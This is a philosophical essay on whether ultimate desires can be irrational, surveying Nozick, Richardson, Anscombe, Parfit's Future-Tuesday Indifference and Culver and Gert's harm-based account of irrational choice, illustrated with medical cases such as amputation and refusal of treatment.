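The American philosopher Robert Nozick tried to go beyond Hume without starting from a list of good things. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), he proposed twenty-three conditions on rational preferences. Some are the usual requirements of decision theory, such as transitivity. Others concern how a person's preferences relate to her preferences about them, as when someone wants cake but wishes she didn't. Still others concern where a desire came from. If a student wants to be a surgeon and discovers that she wants this only because her father used to praise surgeons, her desire is more stable, in Nozick's sense, if it survives the discovery.

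These conditions can expose a conflict, but the student can resolve it in more than one way. She might stop wanting to be a surgeon, or she might decide that her father was right about surgeons. As with Brandt's test, the result depends on how she reacts.

Nozick's conditions about the preconditions of choice go further, because they require particular preferences. A person cannot make choices or act on them unless she is alive and has certain mental abilities. Nozick holds that a rational person therefore prefers, other things being equal, that these preconditions hold. So preferring to be dead for no reason is irrational. This criticizes something a person might want for its own sake, which Hume would not have done.

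The scope of the criticism depends on the phrase "other things being equal". A dying woman in great pain has a reason to want death, so in her case other things are not equal. A harder case is a man who wants to be dead and wants nothing else. The ability to choose serves the ends of almost everyone, but he has no further use for it. The criticism doesn't apply to him if it treats life only as a means to satisfying one's preferences. It does apply if being able to choose is worth something whatever one wants, but that judgement about value needs its own defence. Nozick's condition also doesn't rule out a desire for agony, provided that the agony leaves the person alive and able to make choices.

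### Deliberating about a final end

In his dissertation *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), the American philosopher Henry Richardson argues that a person can reason about final ends, even though they are not means to anything, by *specifying* them. To specify an end is to make it more concrete, and she should do so in the way that makes all her ends fit together best. Richardson bases this on Aristotle's account of practical wisdom, in which a trained perception of the situation helps a person notice which of her ends bear on it.

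Suppose that Ruth, who is eighty, wants both to remain independent and to be close to her daughter, each for its own sake. Her daughter offers to do her shopping and drive her to appointments, and Ruth is inclined to refuse because accepting help seems to mean giving up her independence. She has not yet asked what her independence consists in. It could mean accepting no help from anyone, or deciding for herself how she lives.

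She remembers a recent hospital stay. She hated that the nurses settled things without asking her, but she hadn't minded when a neighbour fetched her clothes. She also sees that refusing every lift would hurt her daughter and leave them with less time together. She concludes that the independence she cares about is deciding for herself. She can now accept the lifts while insisting on choosing her own doctor and staying in her own house.

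Ruth has changed the content of a final end, and she had grounds for changing it in one way and not the other. Deciding for herself is what independence now amounts to for her, so she has not found a means to independence. Nor has she traded some of it for her daughter's company. If she had kept the stricter version out of habit, although it fitted badly with everything else she cared about, we could criticise that version of her end. If her earlier desire was too vague to settle the matter, her reasoning helped to make the end what it is. Otherwise, a Humean may be right that she only discovered what she had wanted all along.

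Richardson extends this account to ends that people value solely for their own sake. In *Ultimate ends*, a chapter of his book *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (Richardson 1994), he considers the worry that ordinary people never deliberate about such ends and that philosophers invented them. He answers with two extended stories about people who do deliberate about them. Because these people begin with roughly Aristotelian or liberal commitments, he also has to address the suspicion that his method just leads them back to the commitments they started with.

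That suspicion is serious when we use Richardson's method to look for irrational ends. Best fit is a relation among ends, so the verdict depends on what else a person wants. The grass counter could deliberate carefully about whether he prefers lawns or meadows, and a cruel man with well-ordered cruel ends would arrive at a refined form of cruelty. Richardson thinks reason can do more. His dissertation argues that objective ends, which people ought to have, are essential to a Kantian theory, and that his account of deliberation can include them. If so, something more than fit with a person's existing ends must make those ends obligatory.

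### Saucers of mud and silent radios

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe proposed a different test in *Intention* (1957). If someone says he wants a saucer of mud, we will ask what he wants it for. He might reply that he likes the smell, or likes owning things. If he insists that he wants it for nothing and finds nothing attractive about it, we no longer understand him. To make the want intelligible, he must give a "desirability characterisation", Anscombe's term for a description that shows what he finds good about the thing.

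Richard Norman turned this into an argument about reasons in 1971. Hubin quotes the main passages, in which the argument runs:

1. A want is rational only if it is intelligible.
2. It is intelligible only if some description of the thing wanted shows why it is desirable.
3. Where there is such a description, it supplies the reason for acting, and the fact that the person wants the thing drops out.

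If Norman is right, wanting never provides an ultimate reason, even when what someone wants is entirely sensible.

Hubin replies that "unintelligible" can mean several things, and that an unintelligible desire still gives a reason in every one of these senses. He imagines a woman named Scarlet who wants a saucer of mud. We may not know what would satisfy her. She might want to own the mud because she thinks ownership brings honour, or to hold it because she thinks this keeps poltergeists away. But we could learn what would satisfy her without finding any purpose, by learning that she wants to have this saucer with her always. We may also have no idea how she came to want it, but people often have intelligible beliefs whose causes we don't know.

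In a sense, we also fail to understand Scarlet herself. If she told us the mud came from her family's land and reminded her of it, we could see what part it played in her life. Without some such story, her wish remains strange. Hubin grants this but says she still has a reason to hold the saucer, whether or not anyone sympathises.

Finally, "unintelligible" might mean that no further reason supports the desire. Hubin answers that this is true of every basic desire, including the desire to avoid pain. The physiology and psychology that nearly all humans share can explain the desire to avoid pain but not Scarlet's desire, but explaining a desire in this way does not justify it.

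Hubin's reply is less decisive than it looks, because it assumes that a basic desire has no reason because no further desire supports it. Hutcheson's regress depends on a similar assumption. Norman claims that some descriptions, such as "it hurts", need no further reason behind them, while others, such as "it is a saucer of mud", do. But he has to explain what makes one description final and the other not, and he cannot do so by pointing out that most people dislike pain and few want mud.

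The American philosopher Warren Quinn proposed an example that lacks even the hint of purpose that wanting a saucer of mud may have. In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), he imagined a man in a psychological state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. The man does not want to hear music or the news, and he does not find the silence unpleasant. Quinn could not see how this state gives the man even a weak reason to turn on a radio. He was arguing most directly against the theory that desiring something is just being disposed to bring it about, but he also drew a broader conclusion about where practical reason gets its authority.

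Raz's explanation of what is missing, in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005), is that reasons make people's choices intelligible to themselves as well as to others. The radio man would presumably be as puzzled by his own behaviour as we are. Raz also denies that having an end creates a reason to pursue it. A would-be murderer doesn't acquire a reason to poison his victim by making the killing his goal, although he would be irrational if he adopted the goal and took no steps towards it.

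Hubin could accept Quinn's verdict on the radio man by appealing to his own suggestion that only what people value gives them reasons, since the radio man doesn't value anything about radios being on. But suppose the man does value it, steadily and on reflection, and is disappointed whenever he passes a silent radio. Hubin must now say that the man has some reason to turn it on, while Norman would still want to know what is good about it. Quinn's example is strong evidence against treating a bare disposition as a source of reasons, but much weaker evidence against Hubin's view, because the revised case doesn't produce the same clear reaction.

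The intelligibility test is also easy to pass. A man who wants agony because he thinks he deserves it, or a rival's ruin because he would enjoy the revenge, has given a desirability characterisation: he has said what he sees as good about his end. The test rules out an end only when the person can say nothing in its favour, so an end can pass even if what the person says for it is false or monstrous.

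### Future-Tuesday Indifference

Parfit's test would catch more. His example is the man, already familiar, who would choose agony on a future Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds that day's pain as much as anyone would. Parfit calls this pattern of concern Future-Tuesday Indifference. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which Hubin quotes, he argues as follows:

1. The man prefers the agony to the mild pain only because the agony will be on a Tuesday.
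2. The fact that a pain will be on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.
3. "Preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational."
4. So the man's preference is irrational.

Parfit says that such a pattern of concern draws an arbitrary line. He suggests that we can find irrational ends by looking for people who give great weight to a distinction that does not deserve it.

Hubin answers that things are arbitrary only from some point of view. Whether a pain is mine or yours may be arbitrary from the moral point of view, but it matters a great deal from the point of view of my own interests. To show that the Tuesday man is irrational, Parfit would have to establish that rationality requires everyone to adopt a point of view from which the day of the week is irrelevant, and Hubin thinks he has not. For any consistent set of desires, it is easy to invent one standard that it meets and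 another that it fails, so failing a particular standard doesn't show that the desires are irrational.

Hubin also argues that the man's inability to give a reason for his indifference doesn't count against him. If the man could explain that Tuesdays are special in some way, his indifference would rest on that belief and would not be basic. Hubin thinks other people can't give a reason for their basic concern to avoid pain on every day of the week either. Even if there were a true standard of what is desirable, Hubin would rather call a desire that departed from it "mistaken" than "irrational", since a false belief need not be irrational. He allows that this last point may be only verbal.

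Sharon Street, who holds that a person's reasons depend on her own evaluative attitudes, defends the Tuesday man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She describes him in detail to see whether he still looks irrational. In his reply *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Richard Chappell reports that she distinguishes two versions of the man.

In one version, he stops being indifferent at midnight, when Tuesday begins. On Monday he schedules an agonising operation for Tuesday to avoid a lesser pain later in the week, and on Tuesday he tries to cancel it. Because his earlier and later selves conflict, it is hard to say whether we object to an irrational preference or to something more like one person's cruelty to another.

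In the other version, the man, whom Street calls Indy, never minds pain on Tuesdays, even while he is feeling it. His psychology follows a regular cycle, and on Tuesdays he becomes detached from pain, much as a Buddhist monk might stay calm while hot coals burn him. Street argues that once we picture Indy vividly, he is not so obviously irrational, because he has the pain but does not suffer from it in the usual way.

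Chappell replies that Indy's Tuesdays differ from his other days in more than name. If captors locked Indy in a dungeon with no calendar, he might notice one morning that he no longer minded his pain, and conclude that it must be Tuesday. Perhaps, then, he has the ordinary preference to have his pains when they won't make him suffer. To test indifference to Tuesdays as such, Chappell says, we must keep the experiences the same and vary only the day. He offers Indy a choice between two sessions in a machine that produces experiences. The Wednesday session would cause him moderate suffering, while the Tuesday session would cause him intense suffering after making him believe it was Wednesday, so that he could not detach himself. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, Chappell thinks he looks as irrational as Parfit's original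 man.

Chappell's version is the fairest test of the three. The man whose concern changes at midnight is a poor test for another reason. A Humean who counts a person's future desires as well as his present ones can already criticise him without criticising what he prefers, since on Tuesday he will want very much to be out of pain. In Chappell's version, we can suppose that the man endorses his choice before, during and after the suffering, or would if he knew what day it was. Street can still say that he acts correctly by his own values, and Chappell has only an intuition to offer in reply.

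The intuition about the Tuesday man does not show that arbitrariness makes ends irrational. Suppose a woman likes coffee every day except Tuesday, when she prefers tea, and cannot explain why. Her preference is as arbitrary as his, but she seems odd at most. His case is different because he chooses the worse of two pains. The argument persuades us only if we already accept that the way agony feels is a reason to avoid it, a reason that plainly still holds on a Tuesday. Without that premise, the man has ignored no reason, and drawing an arbitrary line no longer counts against him.

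Parfit's argument therefore still makes a strong case for one claim about pain, but it doesn't provide a general method for finding irrational ends. It also creates a difficulty for Hubin and Street, who have to say that the man makes no mistake when he chooses intense suffering over moderate suffering, with full knowledge of both, only because of the day of the week. They can say this without contradicting themselves, but a reader who can't believe it has good grounds for thinking that at least one end is irrational because of its object.

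### What the verdicts depend on

Brandt's and Rawls's tests depend on the agent's own psychology, specifically on what he would want or choose once he had the facts. Parfit accordingly classifies as desire-based those theories that base reasons on what would motivate a person after informed deliberation. Richardson's test of fit depends on the agent's other ends, except where Richardson allows for objective ends. Most of Nozick's conditions depend on the agent's other attitudes, but the ones about preconditions are meant to apply to anyone who makes choices.

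The intelligibility test can be read in two ways. If an end is intelligible when other people can sympathise with it, the verdict depends on their psychology rather than the agent's. If an end is intelligible only when there is something good about its object, the verdict does not depend on anyone's psychology. Parfit's claim that agony is worth avoiding on a Tuesday does not depend on anyone's psychology either. Only a test that is independent in this way can fault a well-informed and fully coherent man who wants agony for its own sake, and anyone who uses such a test has to defend the standard it applies.

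## What counts as an adequate reason for Culver and Gert?

Charles Culver, a psychiatrist at Dartmouth Medical School, and Bernard Gert, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, judge people's choices by a standard that does not depend on what they want. The standard is a short list of harms that people need an adequate reason to bring on themselves. Culver and Gert used it to think about patients who refuse treatment, and Gert made it part of a general theory of morality.

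### Why "irrational" comes first

Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, give a rough definition first: to act irrationally is to hurt oneself pointlessly. Their more exact definition has two parts. An action or decision is irrational if

- the person knows, or should know, that she will foreseeably suffer death, pain, disability, loss of freedom or loss of pleasure, or run a greater risk of one of them; and
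- she has no adequate reason for it.

Culver and Gert count all other actions and decisions as rational. The pain may be physical or mental, and the disability may affect the body, the mind or the will. By "knows" they mean "justifiably believes". "Should know" covers carelessness, so a diner who eats fish that has sat in the sun all day may act irrationally even if he never thinks of the danger.

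"Rational" on this account means only "not irrational", so it is not a term of praise. Chang's *Two Conceptions of Reasons for Action* discusses Gert's 1998 book *Morality: Its Nature and Justification* and lists some of his examples of actions that a person can rationally do on a whim, such as wearing pink, cheering for a team and refusing to give to charity. Suicide and giving up the ability to wiggle one's ears can also be rational, but only if there is a reason for them. Gert thinks that actions of these two sorts have nothing important in common except that they are not irrational.

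According to McMaster University's notes on *Common Morality* (2004), Gert started from irrationality because he wanted a definition that would make it absurd to ask, "Why do what is rationally required?" If "rational" meant "efficient", a person could sensibly ask why she should be rational. It is much harder to make sense of someone asking why she shouldn't hurt herself for nothing. In the 1998 book, as Chang reports, Gert calls an action irrational if every fully informed rational person would urge the people she cares about, herself included, not to do it.

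The same idea lies behind the list. In the lecture *Morality versus Slogans*, Gert (1989) defines a harm as something that a person would always avoid for herself and her friends unless she had some reason not to. Death and pain fit this definition, but books do not, because nobody needs a reason not to avoid them. Gert asks his audience to check the list against what they would in fact avoid, but gives no argument for it. He says he has nothing further to say to someone who understands the list and still disagrees.

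The list is only as secure as the agreement behind it, but that agreement is hard to deny. To deny it, a critic would have to name something on the list that she would let happen to a friend for no reason. It is a separate question whether general agreement can show that someone who doesn't share it is irrational.

Gert also lists goods, namely abilities, freedom and pleasure. He thinks people need a reason to let a harm happen to them, but not to pass up a good. Someone who skips a funny film or a trip to the gym because he doesn't feel like going is not irrational. He would be irrational if he went to some trouble, for no reason, to avoid pleasure or make himself weaker. It would also be irrational for him to stay in the path of a speeding truck to win a one-dollar bet.

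### The wart and the cancer

We can apply the definition by asking up to three questions about what a person proposes to do:

1. Will it foreseeably bring her one of the listed harms, or raise her risk of one? If not, it is rational, and there is nothing more to ask.
2. If it will, does she have a reason for doing it? If she has none, it is irrational.
3. If she has a reason, does the harm avoided or the good gained make up for the harm she will suffer? If it does, her reason is adequate and the action is rational. If it doesn't, the action is irrational.

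Suppose a man wants a surgeon to amputate his leg. Losing a leg is a disability, so he needs a reason. In Culver and Gert's first version of the case, which they admit is ridiculous, he has a mildly painful plantar wart (a wart on the sole of the foot) and believes the amputation will end the pain. This belief counts as a reason because it is about relieving a harm, but it is not an adequate one. They say that no one deciding rationally thinks relief from mild pain makes up for the loss of a leg.

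In their second version, he has an osteogenic sarcoma, a bone cancer, in his shin and believes the amputation might stop it from spreading. His reason is now adequate and his decision rational, even though he is not certain the operation will work.

He loses the same leg in both versions, but the harm he hopes to avoid is different. As Culver and Gert explain, whether a reason is adequate depends partly on what it is a reason for, not only on the harm to be avoided. Ending the pain of a wart would be an adequate reason for putting up with a brief sting while a doctor froze it off.

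Whether a reason is adequate also depends on the alternatives, since Culver and Gert compare the harms of two or more courses of action. If a drug with few side effects would cure the man's cancer just as surely, his reason for choosing the amputation would presumably stop being adequate, even though the cancer would be just as deadly. When every option involves comparable harms, more than one may be rational.

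The third question applies only to actions that would be irrational without a reason. A woman might take a walk for pleasure, but nobody needs to ask whether that reason is adequate, because she could rationally take the walk for no reason.

### Reasons, motives and desires

Culver and Gert define a reason in their earlier book, *Philosophy in Medicine* (1982), as a conscious belief that one's action will help oneself or someone else avoid or relieve a harm, or gain a good. Because the belief must be conscious, an unexpected benefit does not make an action rational afterwards. For example, a woman might cut her arm for no reason, and the doctor who stitches it might happen to notice an early cancer. She benefits greatly from the cut, but cutting herself was still irrational because she had no such belief when she did it.

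An action needs a reason only if it harms the agent, but the reason can be a benefit to anyone. Gert calls this a "hybrid" conception of rationality, and his example of a soldier who gives his life to save his comrades shows how it works. The soldier foresees his own death, so he needs a reason. His belief that his action will save his comrades is a reason, even though he gains nothing himself. This reason is also adequate. Gert points out that people regard such a man as a hero and do not think him irrational, and think the same of firefighters who risk their lives for strangers.

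A second soldier who stays under cover is rational too, since he brings no harm on himself. We may think less of him, but that is a moral judgement.

Gert had a moral purpose in counting benefits to other people as reasons. In his lecture, he observes that people blame and punish those who break moral rules, and that they never want anyone to act irrationally. He concludes that doing what morality requires can't be irrational. If only benefits to oneself counted as reasons, a moral action that required personal sacrifice would often be irrational.

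Gert does not claim that immoral actions are irrational. Vandals who smash windows for no reason, sure that nobody will catch them, harm only other people. Gert therefore accepts that what they do is not irrational, though he admits that this result is disconcerting.

Harm to someone else, however, is not a reason for anything. Gert distinguishes a reason from a *motive*, which is a belief that moves a person to act. A man's belief that he will make his enemy suffer may be a strong motive, but it is not a reason, because it is not a belief that anyone will avoid a harm or gain a good. If he can hurt his enemy without harming himself, he needs no reason and is not irrational, even if he is wicked. But he is irrational if he kills himself to make his enemy suffer, unless someone else benefits from that suffering. A prisoner who dies attacking a guard so that the others can escape has a reason,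 because he believes they will go free.

Most people who want revenge expect to enjoy it. Their own pleasure is a good, so their belief that they will feel it is a reason. That reason might be adequate for someone who accepts a small fine to insult an old rival in public, but not for the man who kills himself, because he won't be alive to enjoy anything.

With this distinction, Culver and Gert can criticise ends that pass Anscombe's test of intelligibility. The man who seeks agony because he thinks he deserves it passes that test, but believing that he deserves agony is not the same as believing that anyone will benefit from it. By Culver and Gert's definition, he has a motive but no reason, unless he also expects some benefit, such as relief from guilt.

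Desires are not basic reasons either. According to McMaster University's notes on *Common Morality*, Gert held that a desire gives a reason only if satisfying it would reduce a harm, such as displeasure, or bring someone a benefit, such as pleasure. According to Hubin, the man who touches lamp posts always has some reason to touch the next one. On Gert's view, he has a reason only if he would enjoy touching it or feel uneasy if he didn't, though he doesn't need a reason, because touching lamp posts is harmless.

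The disagreement matters more when a man wants to do something harmful, such as hold his hand in boiling water. If nobody would gain anything from it, Gert can say the man has no reason at all to do it.

### When people rank the harms differently

Some people with a painful fatal illness refuse treatment that would prolong their lives, because they would rather die sooner than suffer longer. Others in the same condition accept the pain to stay alive. Gert regards both choices as rational. He holds that people agree on what is harmful and disagree only about which harms are worse. The disagreement has limits, since nobody thinks it rational to commit suicide to avoid going to the dentist.

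In his lecture, Gert says a reason is adequate only if the harm avoided or the good gained is at least as great as the harm suffered. He admits that he has no procedure for ranking harms and goods, so he has no way to make this comparison when people disagree. Culver and Gert instead count as adequate any reason that "any significant group of competent people regard as adequate." By their definition, a competent person adequately understands the relevant information and appreciates how it applies to her.

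A reason is adequate if even one significant group of people accepts it. Suppose nine in ten competent people would go through a painful treatment for another year of life, and one in ten would refuse it. If one in ten is a significant group, both refusing and accepting are rational. The reason in the wart example is inadequate because no significant group accepts it. Culver and Gert don't give a figure for how large a significant group must be.

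They use the test against doctors who seem to think that nothing justifies refusing a life-saving treatment if the patient would have any significant amount of conscious life afterwards. Most people disagree, so there are adequate reasons for refusing that these doctors do not recognise.

But a person's ranking does not make his reason adequate if nobody else shares it. Suppose a man sincerely thinks that a slightly sore foot is worse than a missing leg. If he still thought so after any amount of vivid information, Brandt's test would count his preference as rational. Culver and Gert would still call it irrational for him to have the leg amputated to relieve the soreness, because no significant group of competent people shares his ranking.

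Gert later made the test more permissive: any reason a competent patient regards as adequate is adequate. He didn't want to call anything irrational that a competent person would regard as rational, because others may treat the label as grounds for overruling that person's decision. This version is hard to reconcile with the wart example. The man with the sore foot may understand everything his surgeon tells him, and if his own opinion is enough, his reason is adequate and the amputation is rational. The test based on groups fits the examples better.

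Culver and Gert think such disagreements seldom matter in hospitals. In their experience of problematic refusals, observers are usually certain that the patient has no reason at all for refusing.

### From beliefs to facts

Culver and Gert's 1990 definition of a reason required only a conscious belief, but by 1998 Gert, as quoted by Chang, also required the belief to be rational. Suppose a man believes that losing a healthy leg will lift a curse from his daughter. He has a weighty reason under the 1990 definition, because he believes he is saving someone from harm, but no reason under the 1998 one, because his belief in the curse is irrational.

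Gert made a larger change in *Common Morality* (2004). According to McMaster University's notes, he now defined a reason as the *fact* that an action reduces a harm or provides a benefit for anybody. Imagine a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades, with good grounds for thinking they are still in the trench, when they have already left. He has an adequate reason under the earlier definitions, because he rationally believes he is saving them, but none under the 2004 definition, because he saves nobody.

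It would be unfair to call the soldier irrational for that, and Gert has a separate term, "personally irrational," for actions that are irrational given the agent's beliefs. The soldier's action was not personally irrational. This brings Gert close to Parfit's distinction between what people have reason to do and what it is rational for them to do.

The group test also changed, from competent people in the 1990 paper to "otherwise rational people" in the later book. The earlier wording has an advantage, because Culver and Gert define competence without mentioning rationality. With the later wording, we have to know who is otherwise rational before we can tell which reasons are adequate.

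None of these changes affects the verdict on someone who knows the relevant facts and has no false beliefs about them. The case that best shows how Culver and Gert judge an end involves such a person.

### The man who wanted to die

Culver and Gert's definition is about actions and decisions, but Gert was also interested early on in criticising desires. In 1977 he published a short paper called "Irrational Desires", listed in Philosophie.ch's *Bernard Gert*, a bibliography of his work. Hubin later argued for the opposite side under the same title. In the 1990 paper, a medical case raises the question of whether a desire can be irrational.

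A severely depressed man enters a psychiatric ward. Several antidepressants, at adequate doses, have not helped him. He says he wants to die, and he refuses all food and fluids in the hope of starving to death. His doctors recommend electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), which passes a current through the brain to set off a brief seizure, but he refuses that too.

He has no delusions and seems to understand his situation. He knows that his doctors think his illness is probably reversible and that ECT would be effective, and he knows he will die if he keeps refusing food and fluids. He says he once enjoyed life but is now so depressed that he does not want to be "cured".

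Culver and Gert check the man's thinking against four legal standards of competence that Appelbaum and Grisso set out in 1988. He meets the first three because he can communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, and appreciate his situation and the likely consequences. The fourth standard asks whether a patient can reach conclusions that are consistent with his starting premises. He meets this too, since refusing fluids is consistent with wanting to die. Any fault in his refusal must therefore lie in the starting premise. Culver and Gert say the main question is "the rationality of this desire to die", not the reasoning that follows from it.

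They also suppose that one day he feels slightly less hopeless and agrees to the treatment. He has learned no new facts and his intellectual abilities are the same, but his mood has changed, and what he wants has changed with it.

In the case of a second patient in the paper, one would criticise only the means. Like the first, he is seriously depressed and drugs have not helped him, but he wants to live and be cured. He accepts that ECT has at least a 60 to 70 per cent chance of curing him, that its risks in his case are very slight, and that without treatment he has a 20 to 30 per cent risk of dying. Yet he dreads ECT so much that he can't bring himself to sign the consent form, and he calls his fear stupid.

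Nothing is wrong with what this second man wants. A follower of Hume could criticise him for failing to pursue it, but could not criticise the first man, who is doing exactly what his end requires. Culver and Gert call both refusals seriously irrational, because each man risks death without an adequate reason.

It is less clear that the first man has no reason at all. Culver and Gert say that his death would not benefit him or anyone else. But he is miserable, mental pain is on their list, and death would end his pain. If he believes this, he has a reason by their own definition. They could reply that the reason is inadequate, because ECT would probably end his misery too and give him back a life he could enjoy. They contrast him with a patient in the last stages of a painful illness, for whom death would be a relief and no treatment would restore an enjoyable life.

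If the man wants to die only to escape his misery, death is a means for him, and we are again criticising his choice of means. But he says he does not want a cure, although a cure would relieve his misery, which suggests that he wants death and not just relief. Still, real patients' motives are rarely so simple, and his case doesn't clearly separate criticism of an end from criticism of a means.

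The man who wants agony for its own sake is a clearer case. Suppose he would take no pleasure in it, it would relieve no guilt, and nobody else would gain from it. Pain is on the list, so he needs a reason, and he has none. Culver and Gert can therefore call his pursuit of agony irrational without finding a false belief or a conflict among his desires.

Suppose he learns that a rich eccentric will pay for a stranger's life-saving operation if he undergoes the agony. He now believes his suffering will save a life, and if that reason is adequate, it is rational for him to go ahead. Culver and Gert's definition, as worded, does not require this belief to motivate him. He may care nothing for the stranger and still want the agony for itself, in which case his end is the same as before, even though his action has become rational. To judge the end, we have to ask whether he could rationally pursue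 it if it brought no such benefit, and by their definition he could not.

We can judge other ends in the same way. Parfit's man who prefers agony on a Tuesday to mild pain on a Wednesday is irrational, because nobody gains anything from the agony falling on a Tuesday. Hume's man who chooses his own total ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness has a reason, since he believes he is sparing someone a harm, but it is presumably as inadequate as the wart. The man who prefers the end of the whole world to a scratch on his finger is irrational if he expects to die with everyone else. If he somehow expects to survive unharmed, his preference is monstrous but not irrational.

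This account rationally allows most ends, including counting blades of grass and keeping a saucer of mud, as long as they don't harm the person who pursues them. It also allows cruelty for its own sake, if the cruel person can get away with it. It comes close to rationally requiring one end, avoiding the listed harms to oneself. A woman who sees a truck coming has to get out of its way, whether or not she wants to live, unless she has an adequate reason to stay, such as pushing a child to safety.

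## Does the Culver and Gert account stand up to criticism?

Culver and Gert's claim that the man who wants agony is irrational depends on their definition of irrationality, which may be circular. Gert's 1998 definition appeals to what fully informed rational people would advise against. A reader who doesn't yet know which actions are irrational can't use this definition to find out, because she doesn't know which people are rational either. Chang mentions the problem in a note and sets it aside. The word "adequate" raises a similar problem.

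### Can agreement make a reason adequate?

Gert can answer the charge about "irrational" by pointing to his list of harms. We can tell whether a plan will cause death, pain or disability without first deciding who is rational.

Suikkanen (2004), in *Normativity of Reasons*, raises a dilemma about this answer, though his target is Joshua Gert, who uses much the same list. If "harm" means whatever makes an action irrational, the definition is empty. If it means particular sensations and losses, Suikkanen doubts that any of them counts in the same way in every situation. Both Gerts mean particular things by "harm", so their definitions are not empty, but they have to defend every item on the list.

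Joshua Gert also removes the rational judges from the definition. He calls an action objectively irrational if and only if virtually everyone would regard it as irrational when fully informed about its nontrivial consequences. The word "irrational" still appears in the definition, but we can find out what people regard as irrational by asking them. Kostas Koukouzelis, who reviewed the book, complains that it doesn't define "fully informed".

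Culver and Gert's account of "adequate" is more directly circular. They define irrationality in terms of adequate reasons, but they call relief from a wart an inadequate reason for losing a leg because no one deciding rationally would accept it. They avoid this circularity when they test a reason by whether a significant group of competent people accepts it, since they define competence without mentioning rationality. But that test makes adequacy depend on what groups of people happen to think.

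Suppose two hundred thousand people come to think that getting rid of a mildly painful wart is worth losing a leg. They understand the surgery, know that a doctor could freeze the wart off, and have no false beliefs about life on one leg. By Culver and Gert's test, a man who has his leg amputated to get rid of a wart now has an adequate reason that he lacked before this group existed, even though nothing about his leg or his wart has changed.

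The test excludes some bizarre reasons, because a reason has to concern a harm avoided or a good gained. If the group wanted to lose their legs only because they disliked even numbers, and nobody gained any pleasure or relief from it, they would have no reason at all, however large the group was. A group that has its facts right but ranks the harms strangely is the difficult case.

Culver and Gert can't dismiss the group as incompetent, because they insist that a decision by itself should never settle whether the person who made it is competent. Gert's later phrase "otherwise rational people" doesn't exclude the group either, since its members may be as rational as anyone else apart from this one ranking.

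A better reply would treat agreement as evidence that a reason is adequate, since Culver and Gert's basic measure of adequacy is whether the reason compensates for the harm. If two hundred thousand clear-headed people thought getting rid of a wart was worth losing a leg, we should ask whether we had overlooked something about warts. But they could still be wrong. On this reading, the group test protects patients from doctors who would impose their own ranking of harms, and a group's agreement doesn't make a reason adequate.

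This reply preserves the verdict on the wart, but Gert must then claim that losing a leg is worse than mild pain, whatever anyone thinks, and he has no way to prove this to someone who disagrees. According to PhilArchive's *Citations of Replies to three critics*, Joshua Gert argued in 2014 that begging the question is perfectly reasonable against certain unreasonable positions. That seems right about the wart, but it doesn't help when people disagree about which positions are unreasonable.

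### Switches and weights

Ruth Chang, a former student of Bernard Gert's, thinks he misunderstood what reasons do. In his 1998 book, he defined them as conscious rational beliefs that can make some otherwise irrational actions rational. Chang calls this a "toggle" conception because it treats a reason as a switch that turns an irrational action rational. She thinks reasons are more like weights, which can make an action more rational without being enough to make it rational.

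Her example is a root canal. Having one for no reason would be irrational, but a woman's belief that it will save her from much worse pain later makes it rational. Suppose the woman also believes that the dentist's nitrous oxide will help her understand Hegel, as the philosopher William James reported it had helped him. This belief alone would not make the root canal rational, but she has more reason to go ahead if she holds both beliefs than if she holds only the one about pain. So her belief about Hegel is also a reason for having the root canal.

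Gert could say that the belief is a reason only for some other action, such as inhaling the gas at a small risk to her health. Chang replies by considering the least irrational of the actions that need a reason. A tingle of pleasure would count a little in favour of that action, even if it were too slight to make it, and therefore any other action, rational.

Gert holds that people need reasons only for actions that would otherwise be irrational. It doesn't follow that meeting this need is all a reason can do, and she suspects that Gert went wrong by concluding too quickly that it is. Nobody needs a reason to drum her fingers on a table, but a chess player may have one if the noise will unnerve her opponent.

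Culver and Gert had already accepted much of this in 1990, when they allowed that people can have reasons for taking a walk and inadequate reasons for an amputation. Neither kind of reason turns an irrational action into a rational one. Gert can therefore drop the 1998 formula and keep the list of harms and goods without changing any verdict about self-harm. Chang considers a similar reading of the 1998 book but rejects it, partly because Gert never explains there when a consideration too weak to make an action rational still counts as a reason for it.

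She also thinks that two of Gert's main ideas survive her objection: that only some rational actions need a reason, and that rationality doesn't require people to do what they have most reason to do. If we also give reasons weights, we can say more about ends. Suppose a retired man could spend his time restoring a church organ or collecting used bus tickets. There may be more reason to restore the organ, since other people will enjoy it, but collecting the tickets isn't irrational.

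### Forty children and two hundred dollars

The idea that reasons have weights is harder to reconcile with Bernard Gert's treatment of other people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons*, a standard principle in ethics is that an option is permissible just when no alternative has weightier reasons behind it. If rationality works the same way, and saving a stranger's life is a weighty enough reason to make dying for it rational, then letting the stranger die to save a small sum should be irrational. But Gert thinks a person can rationally do either.

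Joshua Gert defends this combination with an example that Suikkanen reports. A man could save forty children from starvation and disease by smuggling food and medicine through a war zone, where he might be killed. Taking that risk would be irrational without a strong reason, but the children's need makes it rational. If he could instead give $200 to a charity, with the same chance of saving forty children, and he kept the money, we might call him selfish, but few people would call him irrational. The children's need can therefore justify risking his life without rationally requiring him to give up $200.

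Joshua Gert concludes that reasons have two kinds of strength. *Justifying strength* is a reason's power to make it rational to do something that would otherwise be irrational. *Requiring strength* is a reason's power to make it irrational not to do something. The children's need has much justifying strength but little or no requiring strength, while a threat to the man's own life has plenty of both. Gert finds a parallel in morality, where consent can justify an act without requiring it. A patient's consent may make it permissible for a surgeon to operate, but it doesn't oblige the surgeon to do so.

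Someone who believes in a single kind of strength might answer that these things are only *roughly* equal in importance. The risk to the man's life roughly matches the children's need, which roughly matches $200, but his life need not roughly match $200, because small differences can add up. However, the matches would have to be very rough to link $200 to a human life, and Suikkanen accepts Gert's arguments against this answer. In *Requiring and justifying*, Joshua Gert also claims that his distinction explains such cases better than the idea that we cannot compare the reasons, or the idea that people may disregard some of them.

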